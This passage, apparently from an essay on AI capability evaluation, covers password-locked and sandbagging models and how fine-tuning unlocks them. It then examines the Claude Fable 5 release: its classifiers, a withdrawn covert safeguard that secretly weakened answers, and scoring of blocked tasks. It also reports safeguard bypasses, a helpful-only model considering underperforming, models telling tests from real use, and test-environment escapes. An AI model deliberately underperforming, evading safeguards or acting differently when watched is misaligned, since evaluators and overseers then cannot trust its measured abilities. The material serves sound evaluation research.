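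The models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Without the password, most of them imitated Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters. Greenblatt and colleagues tested them on 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 mathematics problems, 3,726 pieces of faulty code whose mistakes the models had to explain, and 15,439 multiple-choice questions. They kept 30% of each set for elicitation and a separate 20% for measuring the result.

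On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration, repeated many times, was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Training on one subject often recovered performance on others too, even when each subject had its own password.

The quality of the demonstrations limited how much performance the training could recover. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own performance with the password, no matter how many demonstrations they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens conclusions from tests like Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an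 earlier Claude. The same problem will arise for any model that is better at a task than everyone available to demonstrate it.

If evaluators can recognise good answers but can't produce them, they can use reinforcement learning. In experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, this often recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia-1B hardly ever solved a problem, so there was little success to reward. It recovered nothing from a model that, when locked, output tokens from a fixed random distribution.

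That failure matters for models that refuse everything. Greenblatt and colleagues designed all the locked models except the random one to attempt their tasks, but badly. A model that never attempts a task is more like the random one, since none of its outputs earns a reward. Evaluators would have to give it demonstrations or start with some other training that gets it to attempt the task.

The models were also easier to unlock than some others might be. In a smaller experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models that had learned the lock from the beginning of their training needed two to four times as many examples to reach the same performance as models locked by fine-tuning, though the number was still small.

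*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested the methods on larger models, in a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which of them were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability, and on which tests. Two of the five, Cedar and Oak, were locked versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Cedar imitated a model with 8 billion parameters on many tasks. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its "password" was a change in the indentation of the tool description in the prompt.

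The blue team first worked for 160 hours without being allowed to train the models. Much of its effort went into prompts, including worked examples and sixteen other instructions, some of them irrelevant, such as Bible verses. The team included the irrelevant ones as a check, since they shouldn't help an honest model. But they sometimes did, and different honest models improved under different prompts. Cedar improved less than some honest models. The team classified only one of the five models correctly.

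In a second phase, the blue team had 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. For each test, it trained the model on a single worked solution from a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose above its scores with the password, and the team now identified it. The team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking exercises. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

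Fine-tuning on other tasks was less reliable. Training Cedar on one science question improved its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on reasoning or programming didn't improve its hacking. Training against refusals cut both models' refusal rates almost to zero, but their scores on most tests went down. Earlier studies had unlocked models this way, possibly because the training material was closer to the tests. Cedar and Oak hid their ability by making plausible mistakes, so training them not to refuse didn't address the cause. A developer who tests a helpful-only model therefore can't assume that nothing else is lowering its score.

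Taylor and colleagues warn that locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hold back for other reasons, and both of their locked models came from the same original model. The experiments support the fairly narrow conclusion that a little fine-tuning will probably bring out an ability if the model has it and evaluators can supply a good demonstration of the same kind of task. A poor result from prompts alone is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing than a poor result after such fine-tuning.

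### Revealing a skill or teaching it

Oak's result also raises a problem for the method. The password improved Oak's hacking score by only 13 points, but fine-tuning improved it by about 35. The extra 22 points can't measure what the lock was hiding. Perhaps the demonstration brought out an ability that the password didn't, or taught Oak something new. Honest models also improved, including one that gained 10 points on hard science questions after seeing a single solution.

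Noughts and crosses was the clearest case of a demonstration teaching models the answer. After one demonstration, most models did much better, in many cases scoring nearly 100%. Their opponent always made the same moves in reply, so a model could succeed by repeating the game it had just seen.

Harding and Sharadin suggest comparing the amount of fine-tuning with the amount of original training. If a tiny amount of further training is enough, that is indirect evidence that the model already had the ability. This is a sensible starting point, because building a complex skill from nothing should take a lot of training. But in noughts and crosses, a single example can teach a short list of moves, so needing little training isn't enough to show that the model already had the ability. The test also has to use new problems that the model couldn't solve by copying the demonstration.

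Several studies measure how small a change to a model can be and still improve its performance on a whole class of problems. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* compares a model before and after full fine-tuning. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the difference in performance, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Ward, Riechers and Shai trained a rank-1 adapter on a 32-billion-parameter model, which means that the change to each table of weights had to be the product of one column of numbers and one row. The adapted model reached 73% to 90% of the performance of a fully fine-tuned model on reasoning tests.

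These results suggest that the model already had the knowledge, but the number of parameters changed doesn't directly measure how much it learned. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that training on 29 reasoning examples greatly improved a 32-billion-parameter model, while the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved little or got worse. If the examples contained everything needed to reason well, we would expect the smaller models to benefit too. However, larger models might also learn more from the same examples.

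Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring the information that a model absorbs in training. They start from the model's surprise at each correct answer, measured in bits. An answer to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one it was nearly sure of costs almost nothing. We record the cost of each training example just before the model trains on it, add these up, and subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

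excess description length = (total cost of the n training answers when first seen) − n × (average cost of a new answer after training)

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per answer, and both end at 0.1 bits on new questions. The first already has the skill, and training only has to show it what the evaluator wants. Its loss falls to 0.1 after five examples, so its total is 5 × 1 + 995 × 0.1 = 104.5 bits. Subtracting the final loss over all the questions, 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 bits, leaves 4.5 bits. The second model has to learn the skill, and its loss falls steadily throughout training, averaging 0.55. Its total is 550 bits, which leaves 450 after the same subtraction. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second absorbed a hundred times as much information.

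Donoway and colleagues use simple mathematical models to explain why this might happen. A question such as "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4" or for "a simple addition problem", and one example is enough to show which kind of answer is wanted. But a skill may have many separate parts, and a model has to see each one. If a kind of hacking requires 50 techniques and each example shows one at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to see them all. Until then, the model fails on problems that need a technique it hasn't seen.

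*Bits That Count* tests the measure on real models, with tasks that include arithmetic, reading and science questions. It finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In controlled experiments, this pattern depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

The measure has limits. Its value depends on the training method, so evaluators can compare two results only if they trained both models the same way. The value also rises when a model learns the format of an answer, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. More importantly, the measure comes in degrees because many skills are partly present. A model that knows 40 of the 50 techniques will need some teaching and some prompting.

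Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the line by what a model can practically produce within a given budget of sampling and search. Training elicits a capability if it makes an output within reach more common, and creates one if it brings an output within reach for the first time. They show why a common form of reinforcement learning mostly does the former. It rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The ideal result gives each answer a new probability proportional to

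(old probability) × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, any other answer earns 0, and β is 0.1. Each correct answer's weight is multiplied by exp(10), or about 22,000. If the model originally gave correct answers once in a thousand tries, it will now do so about 96% of the time. If it gave them once in a trillion tries, the new rate is still only about one in 45 million. In practice it would be lower, because training could never find a correct answer to reward.

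Even this form of training can have larger effects when a task has several steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* gives the example of a model that gets each of a problem's five steps right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem only 0.24% of the time. If practice on single steps raises each rate to 70%, it solves the whole problem 17% of the time. The paper also reports experiments with invented systems of algebra, training on single operations and testing on chains of two to five. It concludes that training produced a new capability, although every component was already present.

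Whether we call this capability new depends on how many attempts we make. A model with a 0.24% success rate has about a 73% chance of failing all of 128 attempts, and an evaluator who saw that would probably conclude that it can't do the problem. An evaluator who made 2,000 attempts would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one success, and would then say that the training only made an existing ability more reliable. The same source describes studies in which reinforcement learning improved results on the first try but reduced the share of problems solved in many tries, which fits the view that it mostly elicits existing abilities.

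Another kind of evidence comes from unlearning, which is training that developers sometimes use to try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a growing body of work indicating that many unlearning methods only hide the knowledge, since prompts that circumvent the training can often recover it. If a prompt contains none of the supposedly removed facts and the model still outputs them, they must have remained in its weights.

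Recovery through retraining is harder to interpret, because a model trained again on facts that someone tried to remove may be recovering them or learning them afresh. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in studies that undo safety training, but avoid it in their own experiments, where the password proves that the ability survived. Without a password, an evaluator could retrain the model on half of the missing facts and test it on the other half. If the second half can't be inferred from the first, any facts in it that return were still in the model.

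Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to bring out an ability a model already has, whereas teaching it a new one requires more information. A useful report for a developer worried about theft would therefore state how many examples and how much computing power it took to reach a given score on new problems.

### How far the search may go

If any conditions are allowed, the view seems to credit every model with every ability. A prompt can contain the answer to an exercise, and training can teach the exercise to almost any model. Language models also give nearly every string of text some tiny probability, so even UNIFORM, the program that picks tokens at random, would eventually write a perfect solution.

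The objection is correct about an unlimited search, but nobody can carry one out. If UNIFORM chooses from 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular 20-token answer is one in 10^100, so no attacker will ever see that answer. This is why Li and Liu ask what a model can produce within a budget instead of what it could possibly output. They add that the answer depends on the original model, the sampling method, how success is recognised and the computing power available. A claim about capability should therefore state the budget, just as a claim made on Jaster's view should state which facts we hold fixed.

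The purpose of a test can determine its elicitation budget. UK AISI tries to relate its elicitation to different kinds of attackers, who vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A novice with an ordinary account may try a few dozen prompts, while a well-funded group might run the model millions of times or, if it had the weights, retrain it. The same model can be safe when the novice uses it and dangerous when the group does, so one score won't represent both cases.

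A budget doesn't exclude a short prompt that contains the answer. To exclude one, we need Greenblatt and colleagues' rule that a reasonable prompt doesn't supply the capability. The rule clearly excludes a dictionary in a vocabulary test, but it's less clear whether it excludes a ten-page manual in a hacking test, since using a manual well is also a skill. An attacker can put a public manual in the prompt, so a safety test should allow it. We can then check what the model contributed by comparing the result with how well the attacker would do with the manual alone.

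The corresponding rule for fine-tuning is that the training must not teach the task, but the evidence gives only a rough boundary between teaching a capability and revealing it. Training probably revealed an existing capability if a few demonstrations improved performance on many new problems, and probably taught it if the improvement took thousands of examples, each adding a little. For cases in between, evaluators should report how much training was needed without classifying the capability as revealed or taught.

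### The verdict on the four test cases

The model behind a perfect filter can solve the exercise, because it does so whenever the filter is off. An outside evaluator who can't remove the filter will record a score of zero however hard she searches. It would be worse to report her effort as thorough elicitation than to admit that the test never measured the model itself.

Whether the model trained never to attempt the task has the capability depends on whether fine-tuning counts as one of the conditions. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition covers only prompts, and no prompt works, so on their definition the model lacks the capability. They say that the definition leaves out abilities that someone with the weights could easily bring out by fine-tuning. If a small amount of fine-tuning counts, the model probably has the capability, because its developer didn't try to erase the skill and a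 few demonstrations recovered most of the locked models' hidden performance. The evidence from the locked models is indirect, because they made poor attempts and this model makes none. The developer could settle the question by training a copy on a few similar exercises and testing it on new ones.

As on the conditional account, the agent that lacks a tool counts as able if it succeeds once it has the tool. This is the easiest case for the best-performance view, under which evaluators should look for exactly this kind of improvement. The grading fault is a harder case, because an evaluator who keeps trying new prompts might find one that makes the agent leave out the stray space, and would then record a jump in capability when only the formatting had changed.

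The model that never learned the task fails with every prompt, tool and sample that anyone could practically try. It therefore lacks the capability, as long as the evaluator doesn't teach it the task during the search. As on the success view, a weaker model whose useless commands don't count as attempts also lacks the capability. An evaluator can establish only that a search of a stated size found nothing. How strongly that supports "cannot" depends on whether the same search would have found the ability in a model that had it. Evaluators can check this by running the search on a locked model of similar size.

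## Testing the model or the deployed system, with Claude Fable 5 as the case

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same weights under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few vetted organisations that defend important software, through the Project Glasswing programme. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with extra safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the release, describes them as "two configurations of a new large language model". Most independent evaluators could test only Fable 5.

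Fable 5 is close to the hypothetical model behind a perfect filter. Anthropic also tested the weights with the filter off, so we can compare the results with and without it.

### The safeguards and the protest

Most of the new safeguards are classifiers, AI systems that act as filters. At launch, Anthropic listed three areas for them to cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions. It accepted that the classifiers would catch many harmless requests so that it could release the model sooner.

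The original system card (quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, 2026) described a fourth safeguard that the launch announcement didn't list. It applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that spread training across many computers or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. It could do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, or adding a small amount of fine-tuning. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

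Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban is less effective against people who are willing to break it. In a later statement, which Willison also reproduced, Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with few false alarms.

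AI researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected some of their complaints. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's.

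Anthropic quickly backed down. A spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff," and apologised. On 11 June, the company revised the system card, and flagged requests about AI development now fall back to an Opus model, as other flagged requests do. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms as a result.

Outsiders then had very little time to test the model. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both versions, and Anthropic suspended access for all users because it couldn't check their nationality in real time. Both versions became available again on 1 July.

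### Why a block could look like a failure

Most evaluators used Anthropic's programming interface, where they could count the refusals by reading the replies carefully. In Anthropic's own apps, the fallback to another model happened automatically. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. Evaluators using Claude Code had to search the logs to find out which model they were grading.

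Long tasks make this harder, because the switch between models can happen partway through. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, citing the system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench fell back to Opus 4.8 mid-task. If such a trial passes, both models deserve some of the credit, but we can't determine each model's share from the pass rate.

When a model is blocked partway through a task, evaluators can still read the work it did before the block. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, found that on most of its benchmarks the later Fable 5.1 usually refused after it had started work. These runs had a median of four commands and about 1,900 tokens of output before the block, and in 40% of them the model had already opened a data file. A biologist could check whether the analysis had started sensibly, but couldn't tell whether the model would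 have finished it.

The hidden safeguard would have been much worse for evaluators because the log would have contained a complete answer, with no refusal and no sign of another model. A deliberately weakened answer, like a deliberate mistake, can pass Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test for an attempt, and it would then count under their protocol as evidence that the model lacked the ability.

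The safeguard would have affected only 0.03% of traffic, but a benchmark of AI research consists largely of the kind of request it targeted. In September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported a score of 35.03% on five tasks in autonomous language-model research, the highest of any model the firm had tested. If the hidden safeguard had still been running, nobody outside Anthropic could have known whether that score was the best the model could do.

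The methods Anthropic named also make it harder to separate a model from its surroundings. Altering the prompt changes only the background conditions, but fine-tuning changes the weights, which produces a different model by Harding and Sharadin's convention. Some users would then have been getting answers from one model and some from another, both called Fable 5.

Making the safeguard visible meant accepting more false alarms, so evaluators probably lost more answers than they would have under the hidden version. They were still better off, because they could report a refusal they knew about or rerun the task on another model.

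### How evaluators scored the missing answers

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, tested Fable 5 before its release with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the combination 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, the highest score of any model, and reported that about 8% of tasks involved the fallback. The share was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 2% on the firm's test of office work. Most of the affected tasks were scientific.

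Vals AI also saw many refusals, especially on biology and cybersecurity, so it passed refused tasks to Opus 4.8. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains this choice and names the four benchmarks it mainly affected. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a second set of Vals scores, which count every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th.

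Both GPQA figures describe something that users receive. The higher figure better fits people using Anthropic's app, where Opus 4.8 answers the flagged questions. Programmers who leave the programming interface on its default setting get refusals to those questions, so the lower figure fits their case. An evaluator testing the deployed product therefore has to say which deployment she means.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks with checkable results, reported the two models' work separately. According to the same article, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It passed 22.8% of those it completed alone, compared with 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Where Opus 4.8 had taken over, the pass rate was 17.6%. This is the most informative of the published treatments because it gives a result for Fable 5's own work and shows how much is missing. But the classifiers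 determined which tasks Fable 5 completed, and they removed many of the science tasks.

Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, excluded 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 completed. On the 917 tasks that both models completed, Fable 5 scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0. Tessl acknowledges that this near-tie covers only tasks Fable 5 did not refuse. The comparison is fair for those tasks, but someone choosing between the models would also want to know about the 26 refusals.

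The ARC Prize Foundation published no verified score, for a reason unrelated to the classifiers. It tests abstract reasoning with private puzzles and requires the companies it tests to retain none of its data. Anthropic had begun keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic promised not to train on the data, but the foundation had good reason to withhold its puzzles and did so, which meant the model never received the task. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes the general problem that developers want to protect their systems while evaluators need to protect their test questions.

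### The same weights with and without the block

Anthropic published cybersecurity results for Mythos 5 with all safeguards off. It gave no separate scores for Fable 5, because the classifiers fired so consistently on these tests that it expected Fable 5 to perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8, the model that takes over when they fire. We can therefore compare the results for the model without safeguards with those for Opus 4.8.

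| Test | What the figure measures | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | trials that produced a working attack on the browser's code | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench | steps towards a full attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz | targets where the model gained at least some control over memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym | known flaws reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

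On the Firefox test, the weights produced a working attack in 221 of 250 trials (88%). With the classifiers on and Opus 4.8 as the fallback, the expected success rate is about 9%. If the classifiers block the request without a fallback, there is no answer to grade. Anthropic's launch announcement reports that Fable 5 made no progress on the cyber tasks run in this mode. An outsider who saw only those results could wrongly conclude that the weights couldn't attack a browser.

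The size of the gap depends on the task. Opus 4.8 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing a known flaw, so the user loses little when that request is diverted. The two models differ far more at turning a flaw into a working attack. An evaluator who had used only CyberGym would have concluded that the classifiers hardly mattered.

The figures for Opus 4.8 are only an estimate of how Fable 5 performs with its fallback. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 of a possible 300 turns. In real use, Opus 4.8 would therefore start from whatever Mythos-class work those turns had produced, and it might do better with that start than it does alone. Anthropic could check this by running Fable 5 with the fallback on and publishing the result.

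The classifiers are also partly inside the model. The first stage of the cyber safeguard is a probe, which reads Claude's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a second model for a decision. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* says that a flagged prompt never reached Fable 5, but the probe can't read anything until the model has begun to process the prompt. This helps researchers with access to the model's internals, because Harding and Sharadin's suggestion of looking for an ability in a model's internal states requires the model to have processed the task, and in this case it has.

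The Mythos 5 scores also aren't an upper limit on what anyone could get from the weights. Turning off the classifiers leaves any trained reluctance in place, and more elicitation might raise the scores. On ExploitBench, telling the model to keep going when it stopped early raised the average number of steps completed from 10.44 to 10.75 out of 16.

### What users receive and what the weights can do

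*Claude's Benchmark Problems* favours testing the deployed system. A score taken without the classifiers describes a version the public can't use, so it does little to help a developer choose a model. A biology laboratory that bought access to Fable 5 in June because of Mythos 5's results would have found Opus 4.8 answering most of its questions. The article recommends that evaluators report both a model's peak score and the performance customers can count on, which seems right for purchasing decisions.

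Anthropic tested the bare weights on cyber tasks because it considered those results the most relevant to its risk assessment. Those results also describe what Project Glasswing's members have, and what a thief would have after copying the weights without the classifiers. In its discussion of biological weapons, the company says that a highly sophisticated state attacker who made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected abilities, although it doesn't think such attackers are making this a priority. A score for Fable 5 with its classifiers on would not help estimate that risk.

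Safety assessments need system scores as well as weight scores, because most people who might misuse Fable 5 have no way of stealing its weights. They have an ordinary account, and their results depend on the whole system. A regulator worried about these users needs a different system test from the one that suits a customer, because these users won't give up when a classifier stops them. Anthropic notes that its demonstration of Fable 5 making no progress involved no attempts to evade the safeguards.

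UK AISI did try to evade the safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers had found a way to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a whole one. In a public competition that used similar safeguards on Opus 4.8, about 100,000 attempts produced two successes, both on simpler tasks, and no method that worked on all tasks.

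In tests of this kind, a failed attack might mean that the safeguard held or that the model couldn't do the task. Anthropic dealt with this by choosing tasks that its earlier models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete, so if Fable 5 failed one, the safeguard had probably blocked it. This works well for measuring the safeguard, but it limits the tests to tasks that older models can already do, so they don't measure the new model's most advanced abilities.

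The events behind the June suspension show why a regulator needs both kinds of result. Researchers at Amazon had found a prompt that got past the safeguards, and Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave the same work to weaker models, several found the same flaws and every model tested could write the same exploit. The bypass showed that the safeguards could fail, but judging the danger required comparing what Fable 5 had produced with what people could already get elsewhere. A bypass that gave users the skills behind the 88.4% on Firefox would have been far more serious.

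### A score with a date on it

A deployed system's score can change even when the model's weights stay the same. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new cyber classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model's results after its return with those from June. On APEX-SWE, a test of software engineering, it scored 54.8%, about 10 points lower than before. Nearly all of the drop came from tasks in diagnosing faults from a running system's records, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Its score on professional services tasks barely changed.

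Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, but it also writes that the new release "seems to struggle with diagnosis", which makes a block sound like a lost skill. If the classifier sent the debugging tasks to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 may be as good at diagnosis as it was in June. Counting the fallbacks to Opus 4.8 in each group of tasks would show how much of the 19-point drop they explain.

In August, Anthropic loosened the restrictions instead. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Users could then ask Fable 5 about laboratory results and symptoms, but virology, toxicology and the design of molecules remained blocked. Anthropic confirmed that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology blocked. A June biology score for the deployed system would therefore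 have been out of date by the autumn, whereas a test of the weights would still have applied.

The fallback model had changed as well, and blocked biology requests now went to the newer Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks but worse than Mythos 5, and it has almost the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5. A blended score can therefore rise because a company has replaced the fallback model. A fallback model with its own classifiers may also refuse some of the requests it receives.

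When Fable 5.1 appeared on 1 September, Artificial Analysis again used the fallback, which produced about 4% of output tokens. That figure isn't comparable with June's 8%, which was a share of tasks. Vals AI published scores both with and without counting tasks that had needed a fallback as failures. Counting them as failures lowered the Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 85.02% to 79.03%. Refusals remained frequent on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity, and on Eisner's puzzles they were far more common than with Fable 5.

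### What access would settle the question

Suppose an outside evaluator gives Fable 5 a set of hacking exercises and it completes none of them. To find out why, she needs to rerun the exercises on the same weights, with the same tools and time limit but the classifiers off. If the score rises sharply, the classifiers caused the failures. A customer can't make this comparison, because Anthropic decides who may use Mythos 5.

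If the score stays at zero, trained refusals may be the cause, and the evaluator needs a version of the model without them. Anthropic gives some outside testers such a "helpful-only" version, but it may not match the released model. For much of its testing for biological weapons risks, the company used an earlier helpful-only version. It expected this version and the released model to have similar dangerous abilities but didn't compare them directly. Anthropic also noticed that the helpful-only version considered refusing or underperforming on a small share of tasks, but judged the effect too small to change its conclusions. Fine-tuning a copy of the model would give stronger evidence but requires more access.

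UK AISI's work on this release came closest to what is needed. It tested abilities on early versions of Mythos 5 and tested the block on Fable 5's final safeguards. Without the block, the model took over a simulated company network from start to finish in six of ten attempts. The institute could therefore measure what the model itself could do separately from how hard it was to reach those abilities through the public product. But it didn't test the final version of Mythos 5, and it described its safeguard results as interim findings from a compressed testing period.

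Few evaluators can expect this much access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders often get limited access, information and time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. The Fable 5 case suggests that appropriate access for testing dangerous abilities should include at least the released weights with the classifiers off, the deployed system with them on, and a record of each intervention's type, when it happened and which model answered. The record has to include interventions hidden from ordinary users, or the evaluator will mistake them for the model's failures.

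Some evaluators also want access to the model's internals. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outsiders need this as well as the model's answers, because a model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave better during the test. Such access matters most for studying how a model tends to behave. Turning a classifier off is a simpler and more conclusive way to check whether it caused a score of zero.

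Giving everyone this access would be risky. Each person who can use the unfiltered model is another way it might leak or be misused, and the classifiers exist because Anthropic considers that dangerous. The company could run an outside evaluator's exercises itself and send back the results, but she would then have to reveal her questions and trust the company's report. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Holz makes a similar complaint about the laboratories' disclosures that their models had broken out of test environments. He credits them for reporting it but objects that nobody outside could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

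A trusted third party could run private questions on the unfiltered model without revealing either side's secrets to the other. Both sides would have to agree on the third party and on what it could publish. It would also have to repeat its tests of the deployed system whenever the classifiers changed, as they did in July and August, but its results for the unfiltered model would remain valid until the next model.

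After the suspension, Anthropic promised selected parts of the US government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. That would allow officials to make the comparison before release. A benchmark firm such as Vals AI would need its own agreement. Without one, it can report how often the product refuses and how well it performs when it doesn't, but it has no evidence of what the underlying model can do on the blocked tasks.

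## How to score a test when some attempts never happened

An evaluator who can't switch a filter off still has to publish a result, and that result depends heavily on how she handles the tasks the model never attempted. She may make that choice without noticing. Inspect is a program that runs evaluations and collects the results. Its documentation, the UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks*, explains that by default Inspect scores a refused task like any other and typically gives it zero, which is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". An evaluator can change a setting so that each refusal raises an error instead.

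### The parts of a score

When a filter blocks some of the tasks, four quantities determine the score:

- b is the share of tasks that the filter blocks.
- a is the share of the remaining tasks that the model attempts.
- s is the share of those attempts that succeed.
- f is the share of blocked tasks that a fallback model solves, or zero if there is no fallback.

A share 1 − b of the tasks reaches the model, which attempts a of them and succeeds in s of its attempts. The fallback contributes b × f. So

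score = (1 − b) × a × s + b × f

Suppose a filter blocks 40 tasks out of 100, and a fallback solves 20 of those. The model declines 10 of the other 60, attempts 50 and solves 40. The score is 0.6 × 5/6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 60%. But an evaluator could publish any of four figures from these results:

| Treatment of missing attempts | Formula | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | (1 − b) × a × s | 40% | how often the product solves a task without a fallback |
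| Accept the fallback's answers | (1 − b) × a × s + b × f | 60% | how often the product solves a task with this fallback |
| Drop the blocked tasks | a × s | 67% | how often the model solves a task that reaches it |
| Drop the model's refusals too | s | 80% | how often the model's attempts succeed |

None of the four measures how the model would have done on the blocked tasks.

Evaluators rarely publish enough data to calculate every term, but Vals AI came close with Fable 5.1. On SRE Bench, a test of site reliability engineering (keeping online services running), a fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% (60 tasks), or 10.69% (28 tasks) when Vals AI counted the assisted tasks as failures. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (42%), while 32 of the 195 assisted tasks succeeded (16%). On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the same calculation gives 211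 of 244 tasks (86%) for Fable 5.1 alone and 16 of 23 (70%) with help.

Here 42% and 86% are values of a × s, because the counts don't show how many of the unassisted tasks the model attempted. If Fable 5.1 started a task before the fallback took over, f measures the two models' combined performance.

The assisted tasks may have been harder, so the results don't show that Fable 5.1 is much better at SRE Bench than its fallbacks. Vals AI could test this by running the fallback models on the 67 tasks that Fable 5.1 did alone.

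### The case for counting a refusal as wrong

*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese licensing exams for the health professions, counts refusals, unreadable answers and missing outputs as incorrect, so every model is scored on the same 12,484 questions. It also gives the best reason for such strict scoring, which is that a model could otherwise improve its apparent accuracy by declining the questions it found difficult. For example, if a model would get 70 of 100 questions right but skips 25 of the 30 it would get wrong, dropping the skipped questions raises its score from 70% to 93%.

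This is a good reason when the model decides what to skip and the test is meant to measure how many questions it answers correctly. It is a weaker reason when an external filter blocks questions by subject, regardless of how likely the model is to answer them correctly. Strict scoring also penalises some sensible replies. When the benchmark's developers removed the image from questions that had one, models in the GPT-5 family sometimes replied that the figure was missing, which counted as wrong.

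Strict scoring can still keep the distinction. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tests models that grade other models' work. It records a refusal flagged by the provider separately from a reply that its software can't read, because the two are "different facts about a judge" even though neither yields a usable grade.

### Bounds on the missing tasks

We can avoid guessing about the missing tasks by calculating a range. For the lower bound, we assume that the model would have failed all of them, and for the upper bound, that it would have solved all of them:

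lower bound = tasks solved / all tasks

upper bound = (tasks solved + tasks never attempted) / all tasks

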